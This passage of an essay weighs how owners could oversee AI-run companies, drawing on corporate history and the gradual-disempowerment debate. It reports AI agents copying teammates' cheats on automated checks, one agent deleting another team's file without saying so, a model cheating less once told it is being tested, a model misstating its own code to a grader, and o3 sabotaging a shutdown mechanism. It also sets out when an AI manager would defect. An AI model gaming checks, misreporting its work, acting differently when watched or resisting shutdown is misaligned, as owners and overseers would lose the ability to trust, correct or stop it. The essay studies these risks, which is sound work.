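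Misconduct can also spread from one subordinate to another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents based on six leading models. The agents could see their teammates' submissions and could cheat on a task by fooling an automated check. After seeing an accepted cheat, 94 per cent cheated too. Even when an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34 per cent still cheated. The effect carried over to new problems, where 70 per cent of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32 per cent of those that had seen an empty record.

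An AI manager that caught a subordinate cheating would therefore have to keep the other agents from seeing what the subordinate had done. This is awkward for a governance system that relies on shared records. The manager could keep the evidence in a file that only it and the auditors can read, but the subordinates would then have less to learn from.

### Whether badly run companies would disappear

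Where managers fail to police their subordinates, Arbel and colleagues rely on competition. A company whose agents work against one another will waste its assets, run out of computing power and stop operating, so the companies that survive will be those whose agents work toward the same goals.

Competition removes serious faults quickly and small ones slowly. If two companies start at the same size, and one grows by 5 per cent a year while the other, because of waste, grows by 3 per cent, the first takes 36 years to become twice the size of the second. Competition also needs variety to select from, and there will be little if nearly all companies use the same model. It also rewards agreement among a company's AI agents, whatever they agree on. A company whose agents all quietly pursue something its owners would reject could do very well, as long as it stayed profitable.

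### Managers that behave until they can defect

An AI manager might also behave well for years only because it was too weak to do otherwise. AI researchers call its eventual defection a treacherous turn, and a company could hasten it by giving the manager money and legal powers. Arbel and colleagues reply that an AI agent with bad goals would seek resources anyway, and that it had better gather them where courts can see and seize them. An agent that is doing well under the law also has more to lose by breaking it. Other AI-run companies, which profit from an orderly market, would have reason to help stop an agent that defected.

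A simple model illustrates the second point. Suppose owners let an AI manager use a fraction *s* of the company's resources for its own goals. If it defects, it gets everything with probability *p* and otherwise loses everything. A manager that cares only about its expected share of the resources will defect when *p* is greater than *s*. If its chance of success is 4 per cent, a 5 per cent share is enough to keep it loyal. If better abilities raise that chance to 20 per cent, the owners must give it more than 20 per cent.

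The owners must therefore pay a more powerful manager more to keep it loyal, and the amount may be large. Help from other companies would lower *p*, though less reliably if those companies run on copies of the same model. The calculation does not apply to a manager that would refuse to defect even when it would gain by defecting, which is why training matters so much.

*How to Count AIs* responds to the objection that AI-run companies would speed up gradual disempowerment by comparing them with the alternative, in which the profits of automation may go to a few developers. It argues that a government could easily find and tax the assets of registered companies. Even heavy taxes might not discourage work, since AI agents may not prefer leisure to work. As for dangers other than inequality, people could still vote to keep AI out of critical sectors, tie a company's size to its record or require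 a variety of models. All of this assumes that legislators would resist the companies they were trying to restrain, which Delaware's legislators did not do in 2025.

### Testing a manager before hiring it

A board learns about a candidate for chief executive from interviews, references and a career partly shaped by luck. It can instead test an AI manager repeatedly, and so learn more about its conduct than any board has known about a human candidate's. If the manager behaves well in all *n* independent tests, the board can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate of misconduct is below about 3/*n*, or 0.3 per cent after a thousand tests. A manager that makes 100,000 decisions a year could still misbehave up to 300 times.

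Companies can also share the cost of testing, because the results apply to every copy of the model. A $1 million programme would cost 10,000 companies $100 each. A company may be tempted to let the others pay, as small shareholders do with monitoring, but outside organisations already publish some results for free.

One of them is the security company Gray Swan. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, measures how often AI agents cheat in 25 scenarios, which the company keeps private so that developers cannot train on them. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring or crossing a boundary to reach a goal. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

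| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The figures for the Claude models and Grok come from a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). The highest rate in the table is nearly eighty times the lowest, so a company can avoid a lot of misconduct by choosing its model carefully. Choosing a reputable developer isn't enough, since three Google DeepMind models range from 8 to almost 63 per cent. A published ranking also puts pressure on developers, and could do for them some of what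 the labour market does for human managers.

These rates come from scenarios built to reveal cheating, so they are weak evidence of how often agents cheat in ordinary work. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* gives some idea of what happens there. It collects 3,607 public complaints from users about AI agents. About 43 per cent concern agents that did more than they were asked, and only 6 per cent concern the kind of cheating Gray Swan measures. It rates 41 per cent of the incidents as harmless and 3.4 per cent as severe. Nobody has verified the complaints, and nobody knows how many tasks went well for each one. If the pattern is right, though, AI managers may exceed their instructions more often than they cheat.

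Tests are of little use if a manager behaves differently when it knows it is being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes an environment that tempted Claude Fable 5.2 to take a shortcut, which it did in 34 per cent of runs. When peralice added a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour, the rate fell to 7 per cent. The same line reduced the previous version's rate only from 57 to 53 per cent. A board that ran only obvious tests of the newer model would have underestimated its rate of misconduct by a factor of about five.

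This was a few days' work on one environment, and peralice calls it very tentative. Human managers also behave better when auditors are present, and the usual remedy is to audit them unannounced. Owners of an AI manager could instead tell it every day that someone is measuring its behaviour, although that would presumably stop working once the model learned to ignore the message.

### Reading the records

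An AI manager's records may be too long for people to read, so directors would need another AI system to check them. Britain's AI Security Institute used one to look for cheating by leading models in its tests. The monitor read each model's full sequence of reasoning and actions and marked steps that broke the rules. The institute refined it several times to reduce false alarms and checked it against cases that people had found. It still treats the results as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cheating.

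Even an imperfect monitor can save directors a lot of work. Suppose a manager makes 10,000 decisions, 80 of them dishonest, and a monitor catches 90 per cent of the dishonest decisions and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the honest ones. It will flag 72 dishonest decisions and about 99 honest ones, so the directors will have about 171 cases to examine instead of 10,000. If the monitor shares the manager's blind spots and catches only half of the dishonest decisions, the directors will never hear of the other 40.

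Directors can't avoid this trouble by asking the manager. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that models in the same tests, when asked afterwards about their cheating, said less than half the time that it was wrong. A plausible account can also mislead a person who has a good monitor. When an automated grader flagged Fable 5.2 for cheating, peralice read the model's explanations and at first concluded that the grader had a bug, but closer inspection showed that the model had misstated the numbers in its own code. Enron's directors made a similar mistake when they relied on executives for the facts about those executives' deals.

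AI monitors may be biased too. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work and found that they preferred their own output to better human work. A board that asked a model to compare an AI manager's plan with a human rival's might get the wrong answer, especially if the manager ran on the same model. Using a different developer's model and hiding who wrote each plan should reduce the bias, though neither will help with faults that all current models share. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

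Owners can also use the records to put an AI manager back in the position it was in before a decision and run it again with one fact changed, which no corporate auditor could do with a person. If the manager buys from a supplier at $12 a unit when its developer owns the supplier, but refuses the same offer from an unrelated supplier, the directors have found self-dealing without having to judge whether $12 was fair. Repeating the decision many times would also show how much of the result was due to chance, which made it hard for shareholders to infer a human manager's effort from profits. These tests only work if the manager cannot tell a rerun from the real decision.

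### Retraining and restoring

If a human manager is dishonest, the board can usually do no better than dismiss the person and lose their experience. A developer can retrain a dishonest AI model, keeping most of its abilities and correcting every copy. Training can thus replace both pay and reputation by changing what the manager tries to do instead of rewarding it for doing something else.

How well training works depends on how far its lessons carry over to new situations. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026) reports experiments at Anthropic on older Claude models. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas reduced its own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero. Training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, and on stories about AI systems behaving well, also helped. Training on cases that closely resembled the test improved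 the test score but not the results of separate audits.

Training on one kind of misconduct can improve the behaviour that is measured and leave the rest unchanged, as a bonus for test scores can do with a teacher's work. The broader training is more encouraging, because the model practised giving advice and its own behaviour then improved. Running a company is still very different from resolving fictional dilemmas, because the temptations are less obvious and nobody knows the right answer in advance.

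Shareholders usually can't order this retraining. The developer controls the model, and Park's experiments suggest that a customer's instructions cannot remove all the developer's priorities. A company with an AI manager would depend on its supplier to correct it, just as savers depend on fund companies to vote their shares. A large customer might negotiate for changes, but a fault that harms one company's shareholders and pleases the developer's other customers could last a long time.

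Restoring an earlier version is simpler. If an AI manager was reliable in March and an update in April changed its conduct, the company can go back to the March version, provided that the developer still offers it. Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of its models, the numbers that training produces, but preserving a model does not mean that customers can use it. The restored manager would have no information about what happened after it was replaced unless someone gave it the records, which might contain the instructions that caused the trouble. Going back would also not help if the March version already had the fault and no one noticed until April.

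These remedies are hard to combine with the plan to control AI managers through their need for resources. Fines work best on a manager with lasting goals, but such a manager has a reason to resist retraining or replacement, because either could keep it from achieving those goals. *How to Count AIs* acknowledges the problem and cites 2025 experiments by Palisade Research, in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. Some models resisted more when told that no other copy of them existed.

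Arbel and his colleagues suggest that AI agents may come to care more about their company's survival than about any single copy's, and would then let people replace individual copies. But shareholders who have lost confidence in management want to replace all of it, and an AI manager that loses its key loses the company's resources along with its position. Owners may therefore have to choose between a manager that fines can influence and one that will let itself be replaced.

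## Whether humanity's position resembles the shareholders'

The fourth premise of the argument from corporate history is that people who delegate decisions to AI are in the position that shareholders were in. The two positions would be alike in one respect. Someone who held a few AT&T shares in 1929 did no work for the company and had no real say in how it ran, but still collected the dividend. If shareholders could live on ownership alone, people whose labour AI has made unnecessary might be able to as well, depending on what made companies pay dividends.

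### Why institutions serve people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) gives two reasons why economies and governments serve human interests. People can steer them, mainly by voting and choosing what to buy. Economies and governments also need people's labour and thought, so they have to keep people healthy, educated and fairly cooperative, even in countries where nobody votes. As AI replaces human labour and thought, the second reason disappears. The first gets weaker too, because people without wages have less to spend, and a government that doesn't need their taxes or service has less incentive to listen to them.

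Suppose wages make up 60 of a national income of 100, and everyone spends all their income. If automation doubles national income to 200 but reduces total wages to 10, workers' share of spending falls from 60 per cent to 5 per cent. Businesses then have much less reason to make what workers want, even if every AI system has done exactly what its owner asked.

Shareholders usually got their money back with a good return, although by this reasoning they should have done badly. Companies didn't need their labour and, after selling them shares, rarely needed more of their money. For decades shareholders also hardly used their votes. They must therefore have had some protection from outside the company.

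### What shareholders could fall back on

Shareholders who distrusted a company's managers could sell their shares. They could also spread their money over many companies, so one dishonest manager cost them little. Most had other income. A household with $60,000 in wages and $5,000 in dividends would lose about 8 per cent of its income if the dividends stopped, while a household that lived on dividends would lose all of it. Even Pennroad's investors, who had no votes, could sell their certificates and keep earning money from work.

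Shareholders could also turn to courts and legislatures that the managers did not run. The other protections depend on this one, because nobody will buy a share if the courts won't recognise the new owner. Managers did influence the law, as in Delaware in 2025, but Congress still passed the securities laws of the 1930s.

People who depend on AI would have some of the shareholders' protections as individuals. A company can change its AI supplier, and an investor can avoid companies that rely on AI managers. But humanity as a whole can't sell its stake in the economy and buy a different one. If AI does nearly all paid work, most people will have no wages to fall back on. They would need courts and governments more than the shareholders did, and those institutions may also be delegating to AI.

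### When courts and governments delegate too

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson (2025) doubts that people would become poor or powerless just because they stopped earning wages. He expects people to keep owning the capital and to have AI systems invest it for them, much as venture capitalists invest for their clients today. If AI systems earned wages, competition might push those wages down to the cost of running the systems, since anyone can make more copies. If wages stayed higher, governments could tax them at more than 50 per cent and give people the money.

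Kulveit replied in the comments that property rights and taxes both depend on a state willing to enforce them for people's benefit, so people would depend more on the state. Davidson objected that property already depends completely on the state. Someone answering for Kulveit pointed out that people who lose their savings can survive if they can still earn a wage, but a pensioner who loses a pension may starve.

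The state would also depend less on its citizens. A government that confiscated its citizens' savings today would need people to collect the money and police the protests, and some of them might refuse. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to take over much of the work of tax collection, security and the courts. A government could then confiscate savings without its citizens' cooperation.

An AI judge that applied the law faithfully might protect owners better than a human judge, since nobody could bribe it. The main danger is that AI enforcers would share faults with the systems they are supposed to restrain. Suppose an auditor, a regulator and a court each miss one abuse in ten, and an abuse goes unpunished only if all three miss it. If their mistakes are independent, one abuse in a thousand goes unpunished, but the rate rises to one in ten if all three rely on the same model and miss the same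 abuses.

The main difference between the shareholders' position and the one Kulveit and colleagues describe is that, in the shareholders' case, judges, regulators and auditors did not depend on corporate managers to think for them. This difference exists only to the extent that enforcers delegate their thinking to AI. If a country automated its companies but kept people in charge of its courts, police and elections, its citizens would be much closer to the shareholders' position.

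### Whether anyone could refuse

Competition could make it expensive to keep people in charge. Suppose two rival companies each earn 100 a year while people make the decisions. If one hands its decisions to AI, it earns 120 and the other earns 70. If both do, each earns 90, because their advantages cancel out and both now have systems they can't fully control. Each company earns more by delegating, whether or not the other does, but when both delegate, each earns less than if neither had. Kulveit and colleagues think this kind of pressure would affect governments as well as companies.

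Davidson points out that cooperation is easier because the leading AI companies and countries are few and deal with one another repeatedly. In the example, each company could promise to keep people in charge as long as the other does, and to delegate permanently if the other delegates. A company gains by keeping this promise if it values next year's income at two-thirds or more of this year's. If it takes four years to discover that a rival has broken the promise, that threshold rises to about 90 per cent.

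Such breaches may be hard to discover. Davidson, who also tried to build the best case for the opposing view, imagines a country whose AI system has to inspect a second country's training data and code to be sure that the second country's systems will keep a promise. The second country refuses because the inspecting system might pass on its secrets. A commenter added that the parties would have to agree on how to divide the gains from cooperation, and that there is no clearly correct way to divide them.

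Business owners also felt pressure to delegate, but they could resist it, as the Ford family did. Companies whose owners stayed in charge might grow more slowly or have to do without outside investors, but managerial companies did not force them out of business. If AI managers are far better than human ones, owners may not be able to refuse to delegate to them.

### Companies as evidence that ownership works

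In the discussion under the paper's forum post, a commenter suggested that owners of capital would know what their assets were doing and would step in if something went wrong. One of the paper's authors replied that this was already not quite true. The author had very little idea what the companies in their own portfolio were doing, and thought that many chief executives did not understand most of what went on in their own companies.

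The commenter accepted this but thought it made little difference, because companies mostly do what their shareholders want and people are happy to buy the shares. By the same reasoning, AI-run companies would probably pass most of their surplus to their owners, who could spend it on art or on filling the world with happy lizards. The commenter asked for a plausible story in which power went to AI systems rather than to shareholders, dictators or corrupt politicians, who would all have reasons to prevent that.

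The author worried less about a single company going wrong than about the combined effect of many. An executive who finds that a department is doing harm can close it. But if every company in the industry is doing the same harm to stay competitive, closing the department only hands its business to a rival.

The commenter is right that owners can know very little and still do well. But small shareholders could do so because employees, journalists and regulators were watching the companies, and exposed far more frauds than shareholders did. The record also looks favourable to delegation because outsiders tended not to invest where the law would not protect them. Companies are therefore good evidence that AI managers could serve their owners in a society that still had independent watchers and courts, but weaker evidence about a society that had automated those too.

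The argument also covers only owners. Someone who has no shares and cannot sell their labour gets nothing from a company that serves its shareholders perfectly, unless the government taxes the company or makes it serve someone else.

### The landowners who lost their position

*Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment* uses the landed aristocracy as a precedent. Aristocrats controlled politics as well as capital, yet in many countries they lost their dominance peacefully during the Industrial Revolution. The essay attributes this partly to landlords having no idea how much a factory on their land could earn. Farm yields were fairly predictable, so landlords could set a farmer's rent high enough to take nearly everything the farmer produced beyond a bare living.

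If a field yielded £50 a year more than a farmer needed to live on, the landlord could charge almost £50 in rent. A factory there might make £5,000, but a landlord who knew only what farmers paid might gladly accept £100. The factory owner would keep the other £4,900 and could use it to build more factories. People who own computing power could make the same mistake if they rented it to AI agents whose abilities they did not understand, and the agents' gains could then compound. According to the essay, investors would also have even less power over AI managers, who would be faster and better informed, than over human ones.

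The landowners' decline was mostly relative, as people's would be if their wealth grew more slowly than AI agents' wealth. The essay likewise predicts that most people will live better than they do now while AI takes over the economy, and suggests that their political power may last longer than their economic power.

The case of the landowners and industrialists is a poor guide to whether owners can control their agents, because the industrialists were the landowners' competitors, not their agents, and outgrew them. It is better evidence that owning the old kind of wealth does not guarantee a large share of the new kind. Shareholders in the 1920s faced less of this risk because they owned the companies that were growing.

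Good advice might have saved the landowners, who could have sold fields and bought railway shares. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* discusses an essay that predicts that if everyone has an equally good AI investment adviser, everyone will earn the same return and the present distribution of wealth will last indefinitely. Human owners would then stay rich, unlike the landowners, but people who start with nothing would be left permanently behind.

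Advice doesn't help people who aren't allowed to act on it, and a participant in the discussion of Davidson's post noted that most Americans and Canadians had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. This may change, as Anthropic's amended securities filing of November 2026 was for a public sale of shares. Another participant replied that the restrictions apply to AI systems at least as much as to people. The restrictions would therefore increase inequality among people without giving AI an advantage.

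The landowners also lost out to people who wanted secure property themselves. Factory owners had good reason to support courts that enforced contracts and punished theft, and the same courts protected the landowners' remaining estates. AI agents that owned property might want such courts too, as Arbel and his colleagues hope, but those agents would not need the courts to protect human owners.

Some people think that a peaceful decline would not be a tragedy. Matthew Barnett, commenting on Kulveit's (2025) forum post of *Gradual Disempowerment*, wrote that people do not generally regard the aristocracy's loss of influence as a bad thing. A reader of *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment* argued that aristocrats could have tried to stop industrialisation to protect their position, and that AI agents might deserve control over the future just as human children do. Whether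 that is right depends on what moral claims AI agents have. But the aristocrats' descendants remained citizens with the same legal rights as everyone else, and the comparison does not show that humans would be treated the same way.

### Some people or all people

Even if most people lost their influence, a few might keep theirs. Davidson argues that if AI systems did what their controllers wanted, power would probably become extremely concentrated among people who own capital or run governments and AI companies. These people would have truthful AI advisers to warn them if they were about to lose control, and a strong incentive to listen. Davidson guesses that all humans losing power despite well-aligned AI is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

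Kulveit replied that people who keep formal power may lose real power. Britain's tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, descends from bodies that began collecting customs in about the thirteenth century. Early kings had a lot of say over these taxes and could spend the money, but the present king has almost no say over them. Similarly, AI systems that served the American government as an institution might leave its elected leaders with little to do except approve the systems' proposals. If the systems obeyed the president personally, the country would become a dictatorship, which other officials and citizens would resist.

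Another commenter objected that kings did not lose their power quietly. Charles I of England and Louis XVI of France were beheaded after resisting their assemblies, and James II was overthrown. Later British kings gave up their remaining powers knowing what had happened to the others. On this reading, the history of monarchy looks more like a violent takeover followed by surrenders than like gradual disempowerment.

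Davidson's prediction has a close parallel in corporate history, where minority shareholders often lost control to larger shareholders rather than to managers. Remedies for disloyal managers did not help the minority, because a loyal manager would carry out the controlling shareholder's wishes. They needed a court that would rule against the controlling shareholder. If Davidson is right, most people would be in the position of minority shareholders, and making AI more obedient would not protect them unless the AI also obeyed the courts.

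Davidson tried to argue the opposing case and found it more convincing than expected. In it, companies gain customers by selling AI that flatters them, people adopt beliefs that justify giving AI more freedom, and those who want to hear the truth become a shrinking minority. Each step benefits someone in the short run, and none requires AI systems to seek power. Davidson still considers AI systems that deliberately seek power a much greater danger.

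### Resistance while people are still needed

Davidson also argues that a gradual process would give people time to understand the problem and respond. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, expects them to respond forcefully. He criticises Kulveit and colleagues for describing feedback that makes disempowerment worse while neglecting feedback that could slow or reverse it. He thinks they say too little about political movements, social conflict and differences between countries. The European Union, for example, may protect displaced workers better than the United States, while China's government can control how companies use AI.

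Jedlička points to the Luddites, who broke textile machines in 1811 and 1812, and to the farm workers who attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. These revolts had little lasting direct effect, but they make it hard to believe that people would lose their jobs to AI without resisting. American screenwriters demanded limits on the use of AI in their 2023 contract dispute. Jedlička also notes that many of the workers now under threat are skilled professionals, who may organise better than earlier workers did.

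Shareholders eventually responded too, but their votes had lost no power during the thirty-five quiet years before they did. A strike, by contrast, becomes less powerful as AI learns to do the strikers' work. If the amount of essential work that only people can do halved every ten years, a general strike after thirty-five years would stop only about 9 per cent as much of that work as it would today. Political votes need not weaken in this way, but they count only if the officials, police and soldiers who carry out the result, whether human or AI, continue to respect it.

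People may act before they lose this leverage. Jedlička uses "social singularity" to mean a sudden change in society that people bring about because they expect a technological breakthrough. The change could come before the breakthrough and even prevent it, if people restrict AI severely enough. But he accepts that governments could suppress such a movement and entrench the existing order, and that gradual disempowerment could continue for a long time before any revolt. He also warns that although societies have escaped technological traps in the past, they might not escape one set by systems more intelligent than they are.
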